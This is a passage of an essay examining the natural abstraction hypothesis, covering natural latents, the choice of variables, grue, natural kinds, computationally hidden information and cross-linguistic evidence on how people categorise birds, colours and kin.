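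The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two observations. A different division can change the natural latents, as it does for the displays in the house. Bob's latent must explain all the dependence between the observations. For every bit it leaves unexplained, the inequality above allows one more bit of uncertainty in the translation. A mind that never notices that the two banks of dials agree leaves nearly one bit unexplained. Whether the gear is slow or fast is only one bit of information, so the theorem guarantees nothing about whether that mind has a counterpart to Alice's concept.

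Translation in this sense means that a function exists, but finding it may be hard, and the theorem sets no limit on how long it would take to calculate. Wentworth and Lorell add that two minds trying to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

They also give two reasons to expect many minds to form these concepts. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so a mind that has to predict one thing from another through a narrow channel should tend to use it. It is also the largest quantity that you can read from any one of the observations, so a mind that cannot rely on every input should tend to track it. They present both reasons as intuitions and do not prove them.

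The proof of the converse shows how little a translatable mind needs to contain. Bob can use the raw readings of the first bank as his latent, so he could be a hard drive containing only those nine readings. Alice's concept of the gear's speed would still be very nearly a function of what is on the drive.

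## Whether the summary depends on who is looking

The mathematics of natural latents applies only after someone has chosen which variables to observe. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture these as separated in space or time, but their proofs work for any two variables. If different choices of variables lead to different concepts, physics alone doesn't determine which concepts a mind will have.

### Two particles on a line

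Suppose two particles of equal mass lie on a line, with positions measured in centimetres from a marked point. A fair coin toss determines whether both are placed near +10 or both near −10. Each particle's position differs from that value by an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A particle would need an error of more than ten standard deviations to land on the other side of the marked point, so in practice the two are always on the same side.

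The two particles' positions share almost exactly one bit of information, which is the side they are on. If the first particle is at 9.2, the second is also on the right, but knowing the exact figure doesn't help locate the second particle any further. The side is therefore very nearly a natural latent, because it can be determined from either position and accounts for all the information they share.

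You can also describe the particles by their centre of mass, which is the point halfway between them, and their separation, which is the second position minus the first. Here are four typical arrangements.

| First particle | Second particle | Centre of mass | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 1.4 |
| 10.7 | 9.5 | 10.1 | −1.2 |
| −10.4 | −9.0 | −9.7 | 1.4 |
| −9.3 | −10.5 | −9.9 | −1.2 |

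The separation is the difference between the two errors, so it follows the same bell curve on both sides. When two errors are normal and equally spread, their difference is also independent of their average, so the centre of mass and the separation share no information. You can still work out both positions from them, so the description loses no information, but the two no longer share a bit that makes the side stand out.

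This example comes from *Natural Abstractions*, where Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that physicists often use both descriptions. Cruder changes of variables also affect what counts as redundant. If you list one atom's position a thousand times, it becomes highly redundant, and if you merge the two particles into a single variable, no other variable is left for it to share information with. Chan, Lang and Jenner allow that most practical cases might have one intuitively right set of variables, but they call this "extremely speculative" and know of no good theory for finding that set.

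The example is less damaging than it appears, because the centre of mass falls into two clusters 20 centimetres apart. An observer who recorded only that quantity would still have good reason to form the concept of a side. A concept can therefore stand out for reasons other than information shared between two variables.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman found a similar problem in ordinary reasoning from experience. Sider, in *Lewis on Naturalness*, defines an object as "grue" if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or blue and not first observed before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits two different predictions. Someone who generalises using "green" expects an emerald first seen in 3001 to be green, while someone using "grue" expects it to be blue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014)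 explains that Goodman's puzzle shows that learning from experience requires distinguishing predicates that people can safely extend to new cases from those they can't.

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* explains why we can't reject "grue" just because its definition uses "green", "blue" and a date. Let "bleen" mean blue if first observed before 3000 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if first observed before 3000 and bleen otherwise. You can likewise define the particles' centre of mass and separation from their positions, or define their positions from the centre of mass and separation.

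Centre of mass is harder to dismiss than grue because scientists have good reasons to use it. For example, the common centre of mass of the Earth and the Moon, about 4,700 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, follows a smoother path round the sun than the Earth does.

*Green and grue causal variables* extends an earlier result in which two sets of variables describe the same causal system equally well. It considers whether we could choose between them by which variables people can intervene on, or by which give a simpler causal system. For the particles, these tests can give different answers. A finger can push one particle without touching the other, which favours using the positions. But if the particles attract each other and nothing else acts on them, the centre of mass moves at a constant velocity and the separation follows its own equation, which favours using those two variables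 instead. Woodward, a philosopher of causation, argues that some variables are better than others for causal analysis, and defends several criteria for choosing them.

The best criterion for shared concepts is locality. Physical influences pass between neighbours, so eyes and cameras receive information from particular places. Two people who each see a different particle will agree about the side without meeting. A distant astronomer who can detect only the particles' combined gravity will learn mainly about their centre of mass, which also reveals the side. Someone who knew only the separation could not tell the side, but it is hard to think of an instrument that would measure the separation alone. Because real observers can find out the positions separately, the bit that the positions share matters in a way that the lack of a shared bit between the centre of mass and the separation does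 not.

Locality also helps with the grue problem, because two photographs of an emerald both show its colour but neither shows when somebody first observed it. A grue speaker could redescribe the light as well, so this reply moves the problem to the choice of physical variables without entirely removing it. Locality also doesn't determine how large a region should count as one variable. Small patches of a gear all share information about its speed, but if one region contains the whole gearbox, the gear's speed is a detail inside that region.

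David Lewis gave a more general answer in 1983, that some properties are simply more natural than others. Dorr and Hawthorne's example in *Naturalness* is being negatively charged, which Lewis would call much more natural than being either negatively charged or part of a spoon. Lewis suggested that a property is less natural if its definition in terms of perfectly natural properties is longer. This would rule out grue, but it hardly distinguishes position from centre of mass, since an average of two positions has a very short definition.

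According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, some philosophers think that calling some properties more natural than others mistakes human concerns for differences in the world. Even if Lewis is right that some properties are more natural, the natural abstraction hypothesis still needs a reason why minds would use them, because a person who projects "grue" will make no mistakes about emeralds before the year 3000.

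### Speed mixed with temperature

Minds that agree about the variables might still divide the shared information into different concepts. Any patch of a turning gear reveals the gear's speed, through the average motion of the patch's atoms and its distance from the axle, and the gear's temperature, through the atoms' jitter. The patch therefore also reveals every combination of speed and temperature. Wentworth claims that concepts are roughly discrete, which would make only speed and temperature themselves natural. In 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that none of the theory's results showed that concepts are discrete. The mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, with no account of how to divide it into concepts.

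If speed and temperature vary independently, that can be a reason to keep them separate. For example, a gear might be equally likely to turn at 0 or 60 revolutions per minute and, independently, equally likely to be at 20 or 80 degrees.

| Speed | Temperature | Sum | Speed minus temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| 0 | 80 | 80 | −80 |
| 60 | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 60 | 80 | 140 | −20 |

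Speed and temperature take 1 bit each to record, for a total of 2. Their sum and difference take 1.5 bits each, for a total of 3, because they overlap by one bit. With most other proportions, each mixture has four possible values, so recording two mixtures takes 4 bits. A mind that stores its concepts separately and wants to avoid repetition should therefore prefer speed and temperature to mixtures of them.

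Statisticians have a general version of this result. If you mix independent quantities by adding multiples of them, and at most one has a normal distribution, the original quantities are the only independent ones you can recover, apart from their order and units. This fails when more than one is normal. For example, if speed and temperature are independent and both normal, and you measure them in units that give them the same spread, their sum and difference are also independent, so there is no reason to prefer the original pair. The errors of the two particles are another example.

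Real gears are also more complicated than the table. Friction heats a fast gear, so its speed and temperature are related. A learner looking for independent quantities might choose speed and the part of the temperature that friction doesn't explain. This second quantity is useful for finding faults, but a thermometer doesn't measure it.

Mixtures are worse long-distance summaries in the critical magnet because their parts fade at different rates. In condensation, they force a mind to look up more than it needs. Together with independence, these results make discreteness more believable than it was in 2023, but each relies on conditions that nobody has checked for most things people have words for.

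Natural kinds are groupings that reflect the structure of the world rather than human interests. One test for them in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) is that there must be no smooth transition from one kind to another, since people would otherwise have to choose where to draw the line. Chemical elements pass this test because a chlorine atom has 17 protons, an argon atom has 18, and no atom can have a number in between. John Locke also thought genuine species would have gaps between them, but he saw only smooth gradations and concluded that the species people name must be conventional.

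Evolution gives Locke some support. Dupré (2025), in *Disorder*, imagines tracing a tortoise's ancestors back to the last one it shares with an oak tree, then following the other line forward to the oak. There would be few if any sudden jumps. But nearly all the intermediate forms are extinct, so any person or machine studying the organisms alive today will find an enormous gap between tortoises and oaks, whatever the observer cares about.

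The gaps between close relatives can be small or missing even now. Hybrids are common among plants, and many citrus fruits have several ancestral species. The Meyer lemon, for example, is a cross between a citron and a hybrid of a mandarin and a pomelo. Greengrocers call it a lemon, but it doesn't share a single genetic essence with every other lemon. Wentworth's discreteness claim is therefore very plausible for elements, fairly plausible for tortoises and doubtful for some kinds of fruit.

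### What a limited mind keeps

A mind's goals need not affect what it keeps from a summary if it has room for all of it. But a mind with room for only part has to choose what to keep, so a carpenter and a beekeeper looking at the same tree could reasonably remember different things about it.

Wentworth replies that natural abstractions are relevant to many things in many places, so they are likely to matter to whatever a particular mind cares about. Suppose a tree could affect 1,000 distant things. Its position matters to 900 of them, and the kind of fungus on its roots matters to 10. A mind that cares about five of these things, chosen at random, has a 99.999% chance of needing to know the tree's position but only a 5% chance of needing to know about the fungus. Two such minds will almost certainly both need to know the position, but the chance that both need to know about the fungus is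 about one in 400.

But real goals are not random samples. All five things a truffle farmer cares about might be among the ten that depend on the fungus. So the reply is a good explanation of why nearly everyone has a concept of where a tree is, but not a good way to predict what specialists will track.

Wentworth accepts that values affect which abstractions a mind uses. An alien that observes the Earth but cares about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of a tree, just like an alien that has never seen the Earth. But he thinks values do not determine which abstractions are available. This view depends on the available abstractions being discrete. If they formed a continuum, a small difference in values could produce a slightly different concept of a tree.

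Property law is a harder case. American law traditionally gave landowners control of everything above their land, until aeroplanes made this impractical. In the discussion of Wentworth's 2021 statement, one participant took the change in the law as evidence that people shape concepts to suit their purposes. Wentworth replied that the legal definition had only ever been a poor approximation of the concept behind it. Similarly, he said, the people who first saw cells in wood under a microscope did not decide that trees were something else.

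His reply is convincing for trees, because people could keep discovering properties of real trees. It is less convincing for ownership, because the height at which a landowner's control ends seems to depend on what people want from land and flight, and the air has no obvious natural boundary for lawyers to discover.

### Kinds that serve many inquirers

In *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks*, the philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall (2015) proposes that natural kinds are the categories that serve actual inquirers well and would also serve most "neighbouring agents", whose scientific aims and mental abilities differ somewhat from ours. Many different purposes lead to the same categories, much as liquid from all over a bottle flows through its neck. Her account ties natural kinds to interests while trying to avoid making them arbitrary. She rejects the simpler view that natural kinds are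 whichever categories best serve our aims. On that view, three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would form a natural kind if people cared only about picking out that group.

She gives two reasons to expect such bottlenecks in our universe. First, features come in clusters, so inquirers interested in different features of an animal will often group animals in the same way. Second, some things have many uses. Neurons occur in the nervous systems of both snails and seals and help explain many kinds of behaviour, so scientists with different questions need the concept of a neuron.

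This is close to Wentworth's argument that widely relevant information serves most goals. A cluster of features is redundant in his sense because you can work out an animal's kind from several features, just as you can read a gear's speed from several dials. Richard Boyd's theory of natural kinds helps explain why the clusters last. Boyd holds that many kinds are groups whose members' properties tend to sustain one another. Accurate reproduction also keeps many traits together across generations, so an animal's visible features remain a good guide to its hidden ones.

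Franklin-Hall nevertheless argues that natural kinds are not completely independent of us. People decide how close an agent has to be to count as a neighbour. Scientists' priorities also influence which categories science adopts. She cites the philosopher Robin Hendry's suggestion that if early chemists had cared more about reaction speed, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as by atomic number. Deuterium, which is hydrogen with an extra neutron, often reacts more slowly than ordinary hydrogen, so those chemists would have had a reason to treat it as a separate element.

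Even ordinary species categories do not serve every scientific purpose. Some features of the immune system vary widely within a species, and one animal's version can be more similar to a version found in another species than to others in its own. Tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives, so neighbours of different species may have similar patterns. A scientist who studied only these features might have little use for classifying animals by species. Franklin-Hall also assumes that the world has privileged features, such as green rather than grue, so her account does not solve the problem of choosing variables.

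Dupré goes further and argues that classification is always relative to a purpose. Carpenters use "cedar" for several kinds of rot-resistant wood, some of which also repel moths. In Europe this wood comes from trees of the genus *Cedrus*, but the American eastern red cedar is a juniper and the western red cedar is a cypress. Biologists have more than two dozen definitions of "species", some involving ancestry and others ecology, physiology or genetics, and Dupré sees no reason why these should always coincide.

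Dupré defends "promiscuous realism", the view that people can sort things into kinds in "countless legitimate, objectively grounded ways" (quoted in *Promiscuous Realism*). The properties behind each classification are real, so the carpenter isn't mistaken about cedar. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that such pluralism allows the kinds people pick out to differ between individuals, communities and periods.

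Much of this is compatible with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Resistance to rot is information that matters far from the tree and many years after someone cuts it down, so the carpenter's category of cedar may be as natural a summary as the botanist's. A botanist can also quickly learn to recognise it. Dupré's examples are a problem for the claim that there is one natural way to divide up the world, but they don't show that carpenters and botanists cannot learn each other's concepts. If there really are countless legitimate categories, however, two minds with different purposes are less likely to have chosen the same ones.

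In *Real Patterns* (1991), Daniel Dennett argues that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description than listing every detail. He uses the example of the Game of Life, a computer grid in which simple rules decide whether each cell is on or off at the next step. A group of five cells called a glider moves one square diagonally every four steps. Listing every cell in a 1,000 by 1,000 grid takes a million bits, but if the grid contains only a glider, about 24 bits are enough to give its location, direction and stage of movement, so the glider is real on Dennett's account. He also allows that two observers can find different patterns in the same noisy data, each accepting some errors in return for a simpler description, and that neither has to be wrong.

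### Information that is too hard to use

Two minds can have the same information even if neither can make practical use of the other's version. Chan, Lang and Jenner give an extreme example, a one-way permutation, which scrambles a set of values without losing information. Like other one-way functions, it is easy to calculate but, as far as anyone knows, takes an impractical amount of work to reverse.

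For example, you can scramble a whole number x from 1 to 10 by raising 2 to the power x and taking the remainder after dividing by 11. The numbers 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. Each result appears once, so it determines the original number. With numbers this small, you can reverse the process by looking up the result in the list.

A computer can do the same scrambling with a suitably chosen thousand-digit prime in place of 11 and a suitable starting number in place of 2. Scrambling a number then takes about five thousand multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly. The original and the scrambled version share about 3,300 bits, which is all the information in either. But nobody knows a practical way to recover the original on an ordinary computer, though nobody has proved that it is impossible. A large enough quantum computer could do it. Whether an observer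 can use the information therefore depends on which machine they have.

Suppose Alice's latent is the original number and Bob's is the scrambled one. Each is a function of the other, so under the theorems they are the same latent. In practice, Bob's latent would be useless to Alice. When people say that two minds share a concept, they usually mean that translation is reasonably easy, a requirement that ordinary information theory cannot express. Chan, Lang and Jenner contrast the theorems' standard of sameness with the idea, associated with the AI researcher Chris Olah, that different networks develop similar circuits, which would mean they share some methods of calculation as well as information.

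A translation program's running time has to count as well as its length. Millhouse (2021) develops Dennett's idea by arguing that a physical system clearly contains a pattern if a short program can compute our interpretation of it. But a short program can also reverse the scrambling by trying every possible original, even though it would not finish in any realistic amount of time.

Some measures of information take limits on computation into account. V-information, for example, counts only the reduction in uncertainty achievable by the best predictor in a chosen class, such as all programs that finish within a second. For such programs, the scrambled number gives almost no information about the original.

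The existing theorems do not automatically carry over to usable information. The proof of the telephone theorem begins with the fact that information about the start of a chain can never increase from one layer to the next. Usable information can increase, because one layer can unscramble a message so that a later layer with less computing power can read it. Any version of the theorem for minds with limited computing power would therefore need a different proof.

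The best reply to the scrambling problem is that a mind has to use its own concepts. If two photographs display the same thousand-digit number and Bob stores only a scrambled copy of it, his latent explains, in Shannon's sense, why the photographs match. But he cannot predict what either one shows unless he has a fast way to unscramble the number. A mind under pressure to predict quickly has little reason to store useful facts this way. This suggests that the natural latent theorem might have a practical version, in which Bob must be able to make predictions from his latent with a reasonable amount of computation.

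Translation could still be hard, because Bob might have a secret key that Alice lacks and that lets him unscramble the number quickly. Ordinary learning doesn't obviously encourage a mind to encrypt its own concepts, so this may be rare. But even without encryption, a complicated mind could take a lot of computation to decode because it spreads each concept over many parts.

### How much dependence is too much

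The physics argument can hold even if interests vary a lot, as long as it concludes only that minds draw on a common stock of summaries. A botanist and a carpenter can use different ones if each can learn the other's. The stronger conclusion, that humans and machines already use the same high-level objects, requires much more overlap in what they observe and need to predict. It also requires each to store its concepts in a form that the other could decode with reasonable effort. If machines' needs or senses were different enough from ours, they would not be among Franklin-Hall's neighbouring agents, and her bottlenecks would give us no reason to expect them to use our categories.

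Small differences in concepts are tolerable for most purposes. Suppose speed and temperature are independent and normally distributed, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. A machine tracks the speed plus one tenth of the temperature. A mechanic could estimate the speed from this sum with a typical error of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and would have about 3.3 bits of information about the speed. If the machine gave speed and temperature equal weight, the mechanic would have only half a bit.

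But a small difference can matter a great deal if the machine is maximizing its quantity. If the gear can turn at most 3 standard deviations faster than average but can get 100 standard deviations hotter, extra speed adds at most 3 to the machine's quantity and extra heat can add 10. A mechanic who asked for more speed could end up with a very hot gear.

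## Whether everyday human concepts are these summaries

Physicists can most reliably summarise systems such as gases and magnets, using quantities such as energy and magnetisation. But most everyday nouns refer to things like trees and windows. The second premise, human-compatibility, requires these everyday concepts to also be summaries of what matters far away.

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2023 that extending this idea to everyday concepts is a large step. He accepted that even a superintelligence would need to use a gas's energy, or something equivalent, to predict its behavior. But a window is not a conserved quantity, so the definition of a summary has to be loosened to include it. Soares guessed that a definition that loose would also admit a great many other summaries, and that a mind's design, training and goals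 would determine which ones it used.

Wentworth suggested that the concept of a window consists of whatever you could infer about one window from all the others, such as its typical width and tint. Soares worried that this was circular, because you need to know which things are windows before you can learn from them. He also objected that the supporting theorem needed infinitely many variables, and there are only finitely many windows. The later theorems about natural latents don't have this limitation. The circularity doesn't rule out the suggestion either, since clustering programs routinely start with a rough grouping, compute what the members have in common, regroup them and repeat.

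Soares also found a gap that Wentworth acknowledged. Even if a single number explains everything that many observations have in common, there may be no small summary that keeps all the information the observations contain about that number. Suppose a thousand people measure a window's width. If their errors are normal with a known spread, the average contains all the information the measurements provide about the width. If the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve on which wild errors are common, the smallest exact summary is the whole list of measurements. As with the magnet, a much smaller summary will do if some loss is acceptable. The median alone is about 81% as informative as the full list.

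### Temperature, trees, money and justice

Whether a concept fits the definition depends on what the system is, what counts as far away and whether a small summary connects them.

A cup of coffee contains about 8 × 10^24 molecules, but for someone who picks it up in five minutes, its temperature and amount are nearly all that matter. Temperature therefore fits the definition very well. The everyday ideas of hot and cold fit less well. Aluminium at 20 degrees feels much colder than wood at the same temperature, because skin responds to its own temperature and not to the object's. Skin at 33 degrees cools to about 21 where it touches the aluminium, but only to about 30 where it touches the wood. *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* (Wilson and Kemp, 2024) cites heat as a scientific concept that overlaps only partially with its everyday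 counterpart.

One of Wentworth's readers objected that if everyday concepts were already nature's summaries, science would be easy. This is a good objection to the claim that people already have all the summaries, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that most of the concepts people do have are summaries, or rough versions of them.

For a particular tree, a small summary clearly exists. A ten-tonne oak has about 10^30 atoms, but someone who will walk past it tomorrow needs only its position, height and rough shape. The general concept "tree" is harder, because it has to summarise what one tree reveals about others. Wentworth used DNA as an example of what trees share, but an oak is more closely related to a daisy than to a pine. Oaks and pines instead share a tall woody trunk that holds leaves up to the light, a shape that evolved several times. That shape still helps with prediction,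 since anyone who sees a trunk in the fog can expect branches above it and roots below. However, the concept has vague boundaries. Boster, in *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology*, points out that people class scrub oaks as oaks and oaks as trees, yet call the scrub oak itself a shrub.

Money can be summarized in very little information. A bank balance of up to a million dollars, to the nearest cent, takes 27 bits to record, and a shopkeeper on another continent needs to know little else about the account. But the money's own physical state doesn't determine this summary. In November 2016, the Indian government announced that 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes in people's purses were physically the same the next morning, but shopkeepers no longer had to accept them. The system that determines what a banknote can do therefore includes the people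 who use it and their laws.

Justice is the least promising of the four. The verdict in a criminal trial is a small summary that affects police, employers and relatives for decades, but it doesn't include whether the verdict was just. Suppose two people earn $100 together, one by working six hours and the other four. An equal split gives them $50 each, a split by hours gives them $60 and $40, and a split by need could give either of them more. The facts about the work don't determine which split is just. Predicting whether they will quarrel requires knowing what each considers fair, and their opinions may differ.

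One participant in the discussion of Wentworth's 2021 statement expected human ideas of justice to depend on social instincts, which depend on accidents of our evolutionary history. He thought game theory might supply some natural concepts related to justice, but he found the hypothesis more plausible for trees.

### Concepts that become predictive because people use them

The same participant pointed out that if enough influential people use a concept, it becomes important for predicting distant things. Wentworth agreed. An alien who wanted to predict where ships would carry grain would have to learn about money, and probably contracts and national borders.

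This reply extends the hypothesis to social concepts, but it would work equally well for nearly any concept that people took up. If a government taxed emeralds for being grue, a newcomer who wanted to predict tax payments would need the concept "grue". So the reply explains why a newcomer would learn our concepts, but not why we have those concepts rather than others. It also requires the newcomer to care about predicting people. In the case of justice, the newcomer would learn what various people call just. That would be enough to predict their protests, but not to determine which of them was right.

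### Four explanations of agreement

If human concepts come from the structure of the world, people who have never met should often arrive at the same ones. But agreement could have other causes, and each would produce a different pattern of agreement.

| Explanation | Where people should agree most | Where they should differ |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the world | Things that fall into well-separated clusters | Things that vary continuously |
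| Shared senses and brains | Differences that are easy for humans to perceive, even where nature has no gap | Little difference between groups, but other kinds of mind may disagree with humans |
| Shared needs | Things that everyone has to deal with | People with different livelihoods or environments |
| Communication | People who speak the same or neighbouring languages | Groups with little contact |

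These explanations can all be partly right. The difference between them matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis because only agreement that comes from the world should extend to a mind with different senses, needs and neighbours.

### How different peoples sort birds

Boster and his colleagues asked Awajún and Wambis people from the Peruvian Amazon to name preserved birds. They often disagreed about the names, but the species they confused tended to be close relatives in scientific classification.

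In 1987, Boster gave some of the same specimens to American students who had no training in zoology and didn't know South American birds. They sorted 15 songbirds, and separately 15 birds from other groups such as hawks, toucans and woodpeckers, into piles by how similar they looked. He had chosen the two sets so that their scientific family trees had the same structure. The students' groupings agreed considerably with those of the two Amazonian peoples and with those of scientists. The students could not have learned these groupings from the Awajún and had no practical use for the birds, so communication and shared needs are poor explanations for the agreement.

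Agreement was also stronger for the non-songbirds than for the songbirds, which diversified more recently and have less distinct groups. The same students sorted both sets, so the difference must come largely from the birds. This is some of the best evidence that the structure of the world shapes human categories.

However, people might agree for different reasons. Someone comparing a gull, a jay and a cardinal could pick out the gull by its webbed feet, its long beak or its lack of a crest. In 1989, Boster and Roy D'Andrade used 16 measurements of size and colour to work out which features each group of people relied on. All the groups relied on similar features, and all used a different set for songbirds than for other birds. Boster concludes that people pick out the most informative features in similar ways, which he attributes to natural selection. The anthropologist Scott Atran also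 argues that people share a way of thinking about living things. He found that Maya people and Americans both favour groups at roughly the level of species, despite very different amounts of experience with nature.

Wilson and Kemp tried to separate the world's structure from human perception. They studied bird names in Anindilyakwa, Tlingit and Zapotec, three unrelated languages from Australia, Alaska and Mexico. At least 70% of the bird categories in each language matched a group in scientific classification exactly. But a category that contains only one local species matches automatically, which makes this result less impressive. Tlingit has 86 categories for about 130 species, so at least roughly half of the categories must contain only one.

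Their more informative result is that a 1974 classification based mainly on how birds look and behave predicted shared names better than a modern family tree based on ancestry. Adding body measurements such as weight and beak length improved the predictions further. For example, the little eagle and the whistling kite share a name in Anindilyakwa, but the 1974 classification put them in different families. The predicted chance that they share a name was 39% using that classification alone and 66% with the body measurements added. An expanded version of *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification* reports the same pattern across seven languages.

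Wilson and Kemp take this as evidence that categories reflect human perception more than the structure of the world. This conclusion goes beyond their data, because a bird's weight and beak length are facts about the world too. A machine could measure them, and they affect what the bird eats and how it flies. The study shows that folk names match birds' physical traits more closely than their ancestry, as you would expect if people track whatever helps predict a bird's behaviour.

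Agreement also depends on the level of detail. In *What's in a Bird's Name?*, Arcilla, Salazar Samecash and colleagues (2025) recorded 427 bird species in Awajún (also called Aguaruna) territories but identified unique names for only 161 (38%). Earlier studies had suggested that most species had a unique name.

Soils don't fall into distinct groups as birds do. Their texture varies smoothly from clay to gravel. Their colour also varies smoothly, and largely independently of texture. Boster worked with K'ekchi Maya farmers who mainly divided soil into "good earth" and "bad earth", depending on whether it was suitable for growing corn. When things don't form natural clusters, people seem to categorise them according to their needs. Landscapes are similar. *Conceptualisations of landscape differ across European languages* asked speakers of seven languages to list animals, body parts and landscape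 features. They shared the fewest answers for landscape features, which they also found hardest to list.

### Comparing words across languages

*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. It represented each word by a list of numbers based on the contexts where the word appears in text, so that words used in similar ways have similar numbers. A meaning aligns well if its translations have the same neighbours in different languages. For example, if "horse" is close to "saddle" and "race" in English, the word for "horse" in another language should be close to the words for "saddle" and "race" in that language.

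Words for number, quantity and kinship aligned best across languages, while words for natural kinds and common actions aligned much less well. This looks like evidence against human-compatibility, because trees and rivers, unlike numbers, are physical systems. Number and kinship probably aligned better because they have a lot of internal structure. For example, four comes between three and five in every language that has words for them, and every mother has a child.

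Kinship words can align in this sense even if languages draw the boundaries in different places. English divides siblings into brothers and sisters. In Awajún, a man's brother is *yatsu*, a woman's sister is *kai*, and a sibling of the opposite sex is *uma*. The speaker's sex, the sibling's sex and which of the two is older define eight kinds of sibling relationship, which can be grouped under words in 4,140 ways. Boster reports that a comparison of 245 societies found just 12 regularly occurring systems, but only about 10% of societies used the English one.

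Other studies found more agreement between languages on concrete concepts. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) found that concrete concepts were more stable, where a stable concept is one that tends to correspond to a single concept in each other language. There are exceptions even among body parts, such as Swahili's single concept for "belly" and "womb". *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis, Cahill and colleagues, 2023) found that meanings vary less within domains than between them. It also found that concrete meanings such as "hand" and "tree" varied less than abstract ones such as "democracy" and "truth", according to the University of Chicago's *New large-scale data study offers linguistic insight into cross-cultural thinking and communication*. These results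 are compatible with Thompson's if concreteness and internal structure both make meanings more similar across languages, in which case "tree" may vary less than "truth" but more than "seven".

The newest comparison, *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge* (Wang, Qin and Liu, 2026), partly supports the 2020 result. It used two language models to measure how similar the words for each pair of 196 basic concepts were within each of 81 languages. It then checked whether the pairs ranked in the same order of similarity across languages. A score of 1 would mean exactly the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship.

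| Group of concepts | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Social and cultural | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Nature and motion | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The social and cultural group includes numbers and colours, as well as properties such as "long" and "sharp", while kinship is in a separate group with body parts. The study therefore fits the finding about numbers but can't confirm the one about kinship. All the scores are very low, though higher than those Wang and colleagues got by shuffling the concepts. The scores also depend on how well each model represents isolated words in 81 languages, so they shouldn't be read as the proportion of a concept that people share.

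Comparing texts also measures something different from how people sort objects. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* gives the example of "rose", which suggests romance in some languages but not in others. Speakers of all these languages could still agree on which flowers are roses. Low alignment for natural things is therefore weak evidence against the bird studies, in which people handled specimens.

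Thompson and colleagues found that meanings aligned better between languages that were closer geographically, historically or culturally, and Lewis and colleagues also found that nearby languages were more alike. We would expect this if people came to share concepts by communicating, but neighbours also tend to share a climate and a way of life. Needs and surroundings seem to have some effect of their own. *Pathogen stress heightens sensorimotor dimensions in the human collective semantic space* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 countries and examined changes over the past century. It found that the sensory and motor aspects of word meanings were more prominent where or when infectious disease was more severe.

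Brain scans provide evidence that doesn't rely on texts. *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* tested whether a program could identify concepts across speakers of English and Mandarin from patterns of brain activity. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, it scored 0.83 for force, 0.79 for gravity and 0.74 for heat, compared with 0.68 for gossip and 0.49 for probability. These results are mildly encouraging for physical quantities, but forgiveness scored 0.80, and similar physics lessons at school may explain some of the agreement.

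### Colours and rhythms

Colour is a useful test because hue, brightness and saturation vary continuously, with few obvious places to draw a line. Languages nevertheless divide colours in similar ways. In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay found that speakers of 20 languages disagreed about the boundaries of colour words but largely agreed about the best examples. Researchers have since had to revise the pattern several times. Boster writes that an early explanation based on nerve cells in the visual system failed because the cells' two main axes run closer to cherry–teal and chartreuse–violet than to red–green and yellow–blue.

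Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues proposed a more successful explanation in 2018. A speaker sees a colour and chooses a word, and a listener has to work out the colour from the word. Let M be the colour the speaker has in mind, W the word and U the colour the listener is trying to recover. An efficient language minimises

I(M; W) − β × I(W; U)

The trade-off is the same as for a patch of a magnet, but here the word is the summary and the listener's colour replaces the distant spins. A higher β puts more weight on informing the listener, so the best language has more colour categories. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that the colour words of more than a hundred languages were close to the best possible for their level of detail, and that small changes in β explained much of the variation between languages.

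Unlike the magnet example, the colour model measures a listener's errors by how different the colours look to people. The result is strong evidence that human concepts can be efficient summaries, but their efficiency depends on human eyes and on the need to communicate. A mind that saw ultraviolet could follow the same rule and end up with different colour concepts.

Language may also affect how people judge colours. *Color categories are not universal* compared English speakers with speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea with five basic colour terms. Whether colours fell on opposite sides of a category boundary affected both groups' judgments, but only for boundaries in their own language.

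Research on rhythm gives stronger support to the idea that people share concepts because they have similar brains. The ratio between two time intervals can take any value, yet *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) describes a study of 39 groups in 15 countries in which every group was biased towards rhythms with small whole-number ratios, such as 1:1 or 2:1. The groups differed in how strongly they favoured particular ratios, so local music probably matters too.

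### Different concepts behind the same word

People who speak the same language can also differ in their concepts more than they realise. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. Each person answered 36 questions about one animal or politician, each question twice. Their two answers matched 88% of the time, so most of their answers were not random.

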